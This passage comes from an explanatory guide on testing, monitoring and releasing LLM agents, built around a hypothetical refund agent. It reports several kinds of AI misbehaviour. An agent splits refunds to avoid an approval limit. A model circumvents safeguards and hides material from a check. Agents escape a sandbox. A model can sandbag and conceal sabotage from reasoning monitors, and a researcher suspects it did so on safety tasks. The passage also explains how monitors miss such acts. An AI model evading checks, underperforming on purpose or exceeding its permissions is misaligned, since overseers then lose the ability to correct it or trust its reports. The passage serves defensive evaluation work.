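Controls that judge one action at a time are weak against such behavior, because each step can look acceptable. Suppose the refund agent needs approval for any payment above $100. If it refunds a $360 order in four payments of $90, each payment passes the check, but the agent has avoided the approval the shop wanted for large refunds. Trajectory-level monitoring examines the whole sequence of actions to see what the agent is working towards.

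OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents. After finding that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, it trained the model to retain them, and it reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user can then inspect the work and resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the agent had done and when the monitor had intervened.

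OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which gives no figures for the number of incidents, replayed cases, catches or false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same act in a replay, so a replay without trouble may mean only that the monitor had nothing to catch. The replays also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so they don't show how well the monitor handles new kinds of failure. The severity ratings seem lenient too, since one of the missed actions would have stopped every process the model had permission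 to stop on that machine if the command hadn't timed out.

The newsletter thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argues that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. It also argues that forgotten instructions were probably not the real problem. That doubt is well founded for the disguised material, because the model described the check it was avoiding, but less clearly so for the public submission, where two instructions conflicted. The newsletter also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system caught the problem only after it had happened.

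Reporting how many forbidden actions agents attempt, as well as how many the monitor catches, would help settle this dispute. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 50 of every 10,000 runs and the monitor stops 98 percent of the attempts, so one gets through. If training reduces the attempts to 5 and a weaker monitor stops 80 percent, one still gets through. But if the model learned to avoid the monitor entirely, 50 attempts would get through in the first case and only 5 in the second.

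### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 trajectories are bad, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of trajectories that are bad, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of good trajectories that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

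$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to find the 90 real cases. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad trajectories, precision would rise only to 1 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good trajectory in 11,000.

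Operators can reduce the work with staged review, in which a fast monitor examines every run and a slower one examines only the runs the first flags. The table continues the example with a second monitor that keeps 90 percent of the real cases. How many false alarms it removes depends on whether both monitors wrongly flag the same runs.

| Stage | Runs examined | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
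|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second monitor, keeps 1% of false alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second monitor, keeps 20% of false alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

If the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, people have only 181 alarms to read, which takes about 30 hours. But a harmless run that looks suspicious to one monitor will often look suspicious to the other, so the last row may be more realistic. Either way, the second monitor also discards 9 real cases, which brings the total missed to 19.

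*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests ways to detect false successes, runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. A small statistical detector took 1.19 milliseconds per run, while a call to an LLM judge took about 4 seconds. Checking a million runs one after another would take about 20 minutes with the detector and 46 days with the judge. If the judge read only the 10,089 flagged runs, it would need about 11 hours.

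In this study, the detector was both cheaper and more accurate than the best judge. When each method could flag 10 percent of the runs, the detector found 72 percent of the false successes and the judge found 13 percent. An operator who acted only when both flagged a run would therefore catch at most 13 percent, so operators should measure how many false successes a second stage discards before relying on it.

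Half of the detector's flags were false alarms in a test where, judging from the figures, about 7 percent of the runs were false successes. But if failures were as rare as those in the example, a detector that performed equally well would catch 72 of them and raise about 54,000 false alarms, so only 0.13 percent of its alarms would be real.

Some monitors work better side by side than one after the other. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), an LLM judge detected every case of goal drift but only 18 percent of corrupted contexts. A statistical monitor of the agent's activity caught all the corrupted contexts. An operator who acts on an alarm from either one will catch more failures but also get more false alarms.

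Sorting alarms by severity also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a monitor rated misbehavior from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received a 1 or 2 on 13.6 percent of the tasks, too many for people to read in a large deployment. It received a 3 or higher on only 34 tasks (0.063 percent), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could have people read the severe cases and track how often the milder ones occur. A rating of 4 is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Apart from tests designed to trigger that rating, every 4 that OpenAI has recorded was a false alarm, as expected for such rare behavior.

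### Detecting gradual decline

A monitor that judges runs one at a time can miss a slow decline, because no single run looks unusual. In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) describes seven ways systems go wrong in continuous use, and claims that standard metrics miss four of them and detect the other three only after a delay. These metrics include accuracy, similarity to a reference text, and two benchmarks.

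| Failure | Example | Standard metrics, in Pandey's judgment | Own experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early mistake spreads | The system picks the wrong one of two similar clients, and later steps build on it | Partial or late | Yes |
| A tool silently returns incomplete data | A profile service falls back on old values | Miss it | Yes |
| Outputs become repetitive | Users keep seeing the same kind of content | Miss it | Yes |
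| Answers depend on the channel | The same request gets different decisions on the website and through software | Partial or late | No |
| The explanation is wrong | A correct risk warning cites location instead of behavior | Miss it | Yes |
| Quality falls under heavy load | The system skips data to meet a time limit | Partial or late | No |
| A proxy replaces the real goal | Clicks rise while users lose interest | Miss it | No |

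The claim about four and three comes from a table of Pandey's own judgments. Pandey did not run the two benchmarks or the text-similarity measures on these failures in the experiments. Four of the seven types were tested on artificial data, although the limitations section describes the data as public benchmarks. Pandey bases the examples on systems that handle about a billion events a day, but gives no measurements from those systems. Several examples concern recommendation or risk-scoring systems rather than language-model agents.

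Pandey built much of the outcome into the design of the experiments. To show that accuracy misses repetitive outputs, Pandey generated five weeks of data in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the number of content categories fell from 20 to 3. Accuracy could not have revealed the change because Pandey had held it nearly constant. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that real failures usually look like this.

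The proposed replacements have problems too. Pandey recommends entropy, the measure of variety that Khanal and colleagues applied to tool calls, as an early warning. But entropy rose slightly, from 0.965 in the first week to 0.973 in the fourth, while the number of categories fell from 20 to 8. The published numbers fit a calculation that counts only the categories still in use, so an even spread over 8 scores as high as an even spread over 20. A simple count of categories would have shown the drop immediately.

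In the experiment on incomplete data, the monitor raises a warning when more than 20 percent of tool responses are incomplete. But each response it receives is already labeled as complete or incomplete. In practice, an incomplete response looks normal, so someone first has to build a way to recognize it. For example, the shop could require every tool to return the time of its last update and treat old prices as incomplete data.

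Pandey's list is useful as a set of things to watch for, but its numbers don't show how often standard metrics fail. The most plausible general point is that operators need to compare signals that different teams usually track separately. A payment service that slows down every Friday and a rise in wrong refunds on the same days may each look unimportant until someone compares them. Pandey recalls detection delays of several days to several weeks.

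A shop can look for decline directly by having people check a random sample every week. Suppose it checks 200 refunds and the usual error rate is 2 percent, so it expects four errors. Chance alone produces nine or more in about 2 percent of weeks, so nine is a reasonable threshold for an alert if the shop can accept about one false alert a year. If the true error rate doubles to 4 percent, the sample will contain at least nine errors in about 40 percent of weeks, and the shop will take two or three weeks on average to notice. At 10,000 refunds a week, the agent will have made about 500 extra mistakes by then. A larger sample would shorten the delay but cost more.

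The shop can also rerun a fixed set of old cases every week. If the agent's results on these get worse, the cause is probably a change in the model, the prompt or the tools. If only the results with real customers get worse, the customers' requests have probably changed.

Monitors can also become less reliable. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that a monitor calibrated on one small model and moved to another did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones, and raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one 88.5 percent of the time. A model update can therefore disable a monitor when the operator needs it to check the new version.

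### Missing answers, missing coverage and late alarms

The weekly check works only if reviewers can tell whether a refund was right, but real requests don't come with correct answers. Flehmig and colleagues see this as a main reason monitoring methods that work on prepared test sets fail in use. The shop may learn the answer late, as when a customer disputes a charge a month afterwards, or never, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may shop elsewhere. A shop that learns only from complaints will therefore underestimate wrongful refusals, and might conclude that a stricter agent is better.

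Privacy limits monitoring, just as it limits replaying old conversations. Because OpenAI keeps its promise not to store certain customers' data, it can't always explain in detail why its monitor paused or ended a conversation. Unless these customers have kept their own records, they will find it harder to judge whether the alarm was real and to turn the failure into a test.

Coverage depends on how customers connect to the model. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra when the model uses tools in its chat product, its coding agent and its main interface for developers. But some developers send requests without an identifier that links them together. The monitor still checks each request and can send an alert, but it can't combine the requests into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically. If the refund agent worked this way, its four payments of $90 could look like unrelated small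 refunds.

OpenAI also warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent. If a judge takes four seconds and a tool call takes one, an agent can make several more calls before the judge flags a problem. Making the agent wait for the judge at every step would add 40 seconds to a ten-step refund. A sensible compromise is to make it wait only before irreversible actions. OpenAI's separate safeguard against misuse works similarly. It pauses the model's output when the model's internal activity suggests harmful content, and resumes the output only if a second check finds none.

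Stopping an agent late may not reverse the damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the long-running model's public submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The agent had disclosed a useful training method. If it had published customer records, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

### When reasoning reveals less

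OpenAI's monitor reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. An action can have several explanations, and the reasoning may show which is right.

The evidence that monitors get from a model's reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools,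 which it says requires significant computing power.

Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and its reasoning is often short or even empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly closed in several tests but remained in others. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI asked models to reason under odd restrictions, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead a monitor, although these tests don't show that Astra does this on its own.

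OpenAI answers that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, and that the model's own alignment is the main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer. But Astra is also harder to monitor, which weakens the evidence for this answer, because OpenAI's monitor relied on Astra's reasoning to identify misbehavior in the simulated coding tasks. Some of the drop from 73 severe flags to 34 could therefore reflect less informative reasoning instead of better behavior. According to the news site Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks. This is only one researcher's suspicion, but it concerns the kind of behavior that OpenAI's monitors are least able to rule out.

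Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design did not cause the increase in control over reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent, because competitors could extend the technique until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't give a figure for that limit.

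How much a monitor needs informative reasoning from an agent depends on the agent's job. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions were easier to interpret than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a monitor can usually recognize highly destructive acts without seeing the agent's reasoning. The refund agent's worst mistakes would appear in its payments. But an agent that helps evaluate other models could do poor work on purpose, and without informative reasoning, a monitor would have little evidence to tell that apart from an honest mistake.

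## Combining the evidence into a release decision

A shop that has run all of these tests still has to decide whether its agent may refund customers' money. Pan and colleagues advise writing a "reliability case" before giving an AI system more autonomy. It covers the system's purpose, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the evidence that failures are rare, and the changes that would make that evidence out of date. The shop should write the first three parts before it runs any tests, because it is tempting to define failure more leniently after seeing the results.

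### What the agent may do

The refund agent may look up customers and orders, and it may refund a delivered item within 30 days to a payment method in the customer's profile. It first has to verify the customer's identity and get an explicit yes. If the refunds on one order add up to more than $100, an employee has to approve them. The limit applies to the total so that the agent can't avoid it with four payments of $90.

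The shop expects 10,000 requests a week, in English, through the chat on its website. Most customers will be honest, but some will lie or try prompt injection. The agent can't read supplier emails.

A failure is severe if the agent sends money or personal data to the wrong person or gets around the approval limit. It is moderate if the agent grants a refund the policy forbids, refuses one the policy allows, or skips the confirmation.

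Handing a customer to an employee is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the agent recognizes that it lacks the information to decide. But an agent that handed over every customer would then pass every test. The shop can prevent this by counting it as a moderate failure when the agent hands over an ordinary return.

### The order of the tests

The table shows one possible sequence. The thresholds in this section are illustrative, and a jeweler would want stricter ones than a shop selling water bottles.

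| Stage | What it adds | Threshold to pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the tests | Confidence that failures are the agent's fault | A scripted solution passes every task, an empty reply passes none | Repair the tests |
| 300 ordinary requests, ten runs each | Success rate and consistency | All ten runs succeed on 95% of tasks, no severe failures | Read the logs and fix the cause |
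| The same requests with rewording, tool faults and outdated data | Effect of ordinary disturbances | Success rate at most 3 points lower, no severe failures | Change the tools or scaffold |
| Flawed histories and repeated summaries | Whether rules hold in long runs | Every rule survives five summaries, no severe failures | Move the rules to the system message or into software |
| 4,000 attacks with all safeguards on | What a hostile customer can achieve | No severe failures | Block the action or remove the permission |
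| Replay of 5,000 recent conversations | Failure rates for the shop's real mix of requests | Moderate failures no more common than among employees | Fix the cause and add the cases to the ordinary tests |
| Trial run, then limited release | Behavior with live systems and real customers | No severe failures at each step | Go back a step |

The shop runs cheap tests first to rule out weak candidates before it pays for expensive ones. Red-teaming comes after the ordinary tests because fixing ordinary faults often means changing the prompt, which would make earlier attack results out of date. After any fix, the shop should rerun every stage the fix could affect, using tasks that nobody used to design the fix.

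The agent has to pass each stage separately, because an average can hide failure in one area. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) tested 13 models as agents in 100 invented office scenarios. Qwen3-32B passed all 26 scenarios that tested ordinary reliability and all 20 that tested resistance to manipulated inputs. But it failed 20 of the 22 safety scenarios, such as one where someone gives a plausible reason for sending confidential data outside the company.

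### How many clean runs a claim needs

Passing the second stage requires 3,000 runs without a severe failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

3,000 clean runs support the claim that the agent fails severely in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. That could still mean up to ten severe failures a week at 10,000 requests a week, or up to ten a day for a large retailer with 10,000 requests a day.

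A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. The shop would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim. The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails severely only once in 10,000 cases has a 26 percent chance of at least one severe failure in 3,000 runs.

The bound is also too optimistic here, because the 3,000 runs are not independent. They consist of ten runs on each of 300 tasks. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, nine of the ten runs add nothing, and the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. For cases in between, the shop can use the same kind of formula as for correlated votes:

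$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 runs count as about 811 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.37 percent, or 37 severe failures a week. A shop that has seen no severe failures can't measure their correlation, so it has to use the correlation measured for more common failures. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would give a tighter bound but no information about consistency.

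Different tasks can also share a cause of failure. Suppose every test uses a copy of the payment software that reports prices in dollars, while the live version reports them in cents. The agent could fail on every real order, however many tests it had passed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varied test items partly because peculiarities that items share can distort the results.

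Pan and colleagues use records of self-driving cars on California roads to show how much dependence between events can matter. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode, and these seemed to become slightly rarer per mile over two years. If the events were independent, the trend would be 1.9 times its standard error, which is almost statistically significant. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independence implies, and with a correction for this the trend was only 1.3 times its standard error. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress.

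Some claims would take too many runs to test. To show that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in a million requests, the shop would need three million independent runs without a wrong payment. It is better to have the payment tool reject any account outside the verified customer's profile, because the tool is ordinary software and much easier to check than the agent. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its access as you would for an untrusted account. The shop still has to test the identity check, since the tool would pay a thief who passed it.

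### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the whole configuration, which includes the model, prompt, tools, memory, permissions and safeguards. Qi and colleagues designed two safeguards after studying the failures of one small model, Qwen3-8B. One marks every tool result as untrusted data, and the other blocks high-risk actions as if they were waiting for a person's approval. The researchers then added both safeguards, unchanged, to the 13 other models and measured the share of scenarios each model failed, weighted by severity.

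For 12 of the 13 models, this share fell by at least 0.13, and for gpt-oss-120B it fell from 0.481 to zero. For Qwen3-32B it fell only from 0.462 to 0.443, because most of that model's failures came from harmful requests made directly by the user, which marking tool results was not designed to stop. A company that tested its safeguards on another model and then switched to Qwen3-32B would have had little protection. Even the result for gpt-oss-120B is limited evidence, since zero failures in 22 safety scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of about 13 percent. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is too small to support firm conclusions about individual models.

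Some changes that call for a retest are easy to overlook, such as moving the same model to a different cloud provider. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request can succeed through OpenAI's own service but fail through Microsoft's Azure because of a content filter. A tool call with one misplaced comma can also fail in a scaffold that parses it strictly but work in one that corrects it.

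They want researchers to keep the scaffold fixed when comparing models, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. They distinguish this from testing a finished product. The shop can use such comparisons to choose candidate models, but its release decision has to be based on tests of its own configuration.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | All stages, plus handovers from the old model and calibration of the monitor |
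| Prompt or policy | Ordinary requests, rewording, summaries and attacks |
| Tool | Requests that use the tool, faults and outdated data, attacks through its results |
| Memory or summarizer | Flawed histories, outdated facts, lost rules and planted memories |
| Permissions | All tests for severe failures, attacks, and the trial run |

A provider may also update a model without notice. The shop should ask for a fixed version if one is available, and the weekly rerun of old cases may reveal unannounced changes.

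### From a trial run to real refunds

In the trial run, the agent receives real requests and proposes a decision on each, but employees make the actual decisions and write the replies. When the two disagree, a second employee judges the case without knowing which decision was the agent's. This tests the agent on live data without letting it pay anyone. But it doesn't show how customers would react to the agent's messages, because customers never see them.

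Next, the agent talks to customers while an employee approves every refund. If the agent proposes a severe mistake in 1 of 100 cases and the employee catches nine out of ten, a severe mistake gets through in 1 of 1,000 cases. Without the employee, the agent would have to make severe mistakes in no more than 1 of 1,000 cases to protect customers equally well. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent clean runs, compared with 300 for a rate of 1 in 100. Employees who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them closely, so the shop can plant a few wrong proposals to estimate how many mistakes they catch.

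The shop can then let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 by itself for 1 percent of customers. That is about 100 requests a week, so the shop risks at most $2,000 a week in refunds, although this cap doesn't limit harm from disclosed personal data. Collecting 3,000 clean cases at this rate would take 30 weeks. With 10 percent of customers it would take three weeks, but the shop would risk up to $20,000 a week.

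Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It says companies should test the agent's entire workflow, limit early access to certain users or features, and have failsafes ready, according to *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Pan and colleagues would require human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.

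The shop should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the previous version, such as one severe failure or two bad weekly samples in a row, and keep that version ready to run. Rolling back doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, but holding each payment for an hour would give the shop time to cancel some. The older version may also read false memories the newer one stored, so the shop has to restore the agent's memory from before the update as well.

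### Four ways to organize the evidence

Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to organize such evidence. Qi and colleagues concentrate on choosing what to test. Their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF) divides possible situations by features such as task, tools and social pressure, and estimates how common each kind is and how much harm a failure would do. The overall score for a property such as safety is a weighted average:

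$$\hat T = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\, m(s)}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

where $m(s)$ is the agent's result in situation $s$ and $w(s)$ is the weight of that situation. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary returns, which make up 99 percent of requests, and on 10 percent of requests about someone else's order, which make up the rest. Weighted by frequency, its failure rate is about 0.2 percent. With equal weights it is about 5 percent. The first figure predicts how often the shop will see failures, while the second draws attention to a rare but dangerous kind of request, so the shop should report both.

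The HAAF experiment does not test whether this sampling works. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, ran them in an artificial setting, and did not measure how often such situations arise in real use. A shop can measure this by replaying its own recent conversations.

Pan and colleagues use reliability engineering, which also accounts for the amount of use and how long evidence remains valid. Five wrong refunds in 500 is a much worse record than five in 50,000, so each failure report needs to include the number of cases handled and the configuration in use. Their completed example of a reliability case is for self-driving cars. They say that it could be adapted to agents, but that nobody has yet collected field records detailed enough to estimate agents' failure rates.

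*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes evaluation as part of an organization's decision-making, with test results determining whether it releases an agent, widens its role, gives it more autonomy or withdraws it. The organization should therefore keep the tests, thresholds and grading rules so that an auditor can check the decision later. The paper also separates risk assessment, which determines what harm is acceptable, from evaluation, which measures whether harm occurs. This separation clarifies who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't help the shop choose a threshold.

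A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. It begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The refund agent's main claim might be that it will cause no more than one severe failure a month. To support it, the shop would need to show that:

- the payment tool blocks accounts outside the customer's profile
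- the agent almost never skips the identity check
- the monitor detects failures soon enough to cancel the payment
- real requests resemble the ones in the tests

Laying out the argument this way shows where evidence is missing. One failure a month means about 1 in 43,000 requests, so 3,000 clean runs are far too few to support the main claim on their own. The shop would have to rely much more on the payment tool and on canceling payments, or make a weaker claim. If an LLM judge decides whether the agent checked the customer's identity, the shop also needs evidence of how many skipped checks the judge misses.

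A safety case is probably the best overall structure for the shop, because it connects each test to a reason for releasing the agent. But a convincing safety case can still omit a danger its writers didn't foresee. For example, one based on OpenAI's validated sandbox could have looked sound until the agents escaped.

### Official guidance and voluntary commitments

El Filali and Bedar found that regulators increasingly require evaluation but avoid specifying benchmarks, metrics or methods. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art but gives little guidance on what they should contain.

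The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting more detailed guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers agents as well as language models, and acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose. NIST followed in August with a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organization's own goals. Public comments closed on October 6.

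Less guidance exists for the period after release. In another NIST publication, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems are still at an early stage. Combining several kinds of test is also a fairly new official practice. NIST (2025) describes its pilot project, which combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, as the first of its kind.

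The International Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance largely excludes agents and refers readers to other work, including Rabanser and colleagues' study of reliability. Like Kirgis and colleagues, the Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgments.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The shop could use a fixed rule to refund every eligible return under $10. The agent would then handle fewer cases, and attackers would have fewer opportunities to manipulate it.

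After the July 2026 incidents, laboratories and evaluators made commitments that mostly concern their own testing. The shop could adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own severe alerts, but the commitments are not evidence of how often a model will skip an identity check in the shop's configuration.

### Objections to the pipeline

Testing on this scale is expensive, and Tabassi and colleagues warn that the cost limits who can do it. Software can grade most of the simulated runs, but people have to check the real refunds. At three minutes each, 3,000 refunds take 150 hours. That is reasonable for a shop with 10,000 requests a week, because handling them by hand at five minutes each would take its employees more than 800 hours a week. A shop with 50 requests a week would need about 36 weeks to recover the time spent checking, so it would probably do better with a fixed rule.

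Developers may also start trying to meet the threshold rather than make the agent safer. An agent that fails severely in 1 of 1,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a severe failure. If its developers can take the test up to ten times, making trivial changes to the prompt between attempts, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 40 percent. The shop should therefore record every attempt and keep some tests hidden from the developers. It should also replace hidden tests after using them to reject an agent, because the reasons for the rejection reveal some of what the tests contain.

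Precise figures can seem more certain than they are. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or misstate the uncertainty. The bound of 0.37 percent, for example, assumes a correlation of 0.3. It would be 0.19 percent with a correlation of 0.1 and 0.64 percent with a correlation of 0.6. The shop should report that range and the assumptions behind it. A threshold is still useful even if the bound is rough, since an agent that fails severely five times in 3,000 runs is clearly not ready.

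The people who judge the evidence often want the agent released, because the shop's developers have worked on it for months and the vendor wants to sell it. The shop can let someone outside the project set the thresholds and veto the release, but a small company may have nobody suitable. Outside evaluators could help, although Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain them, and an evaluator chosen and paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Before relying on such an evaluation, the shop should ask who selected the tests, whether the evaluator could publish an unfavorable result, and whether the shop can read the logs of failed runs.
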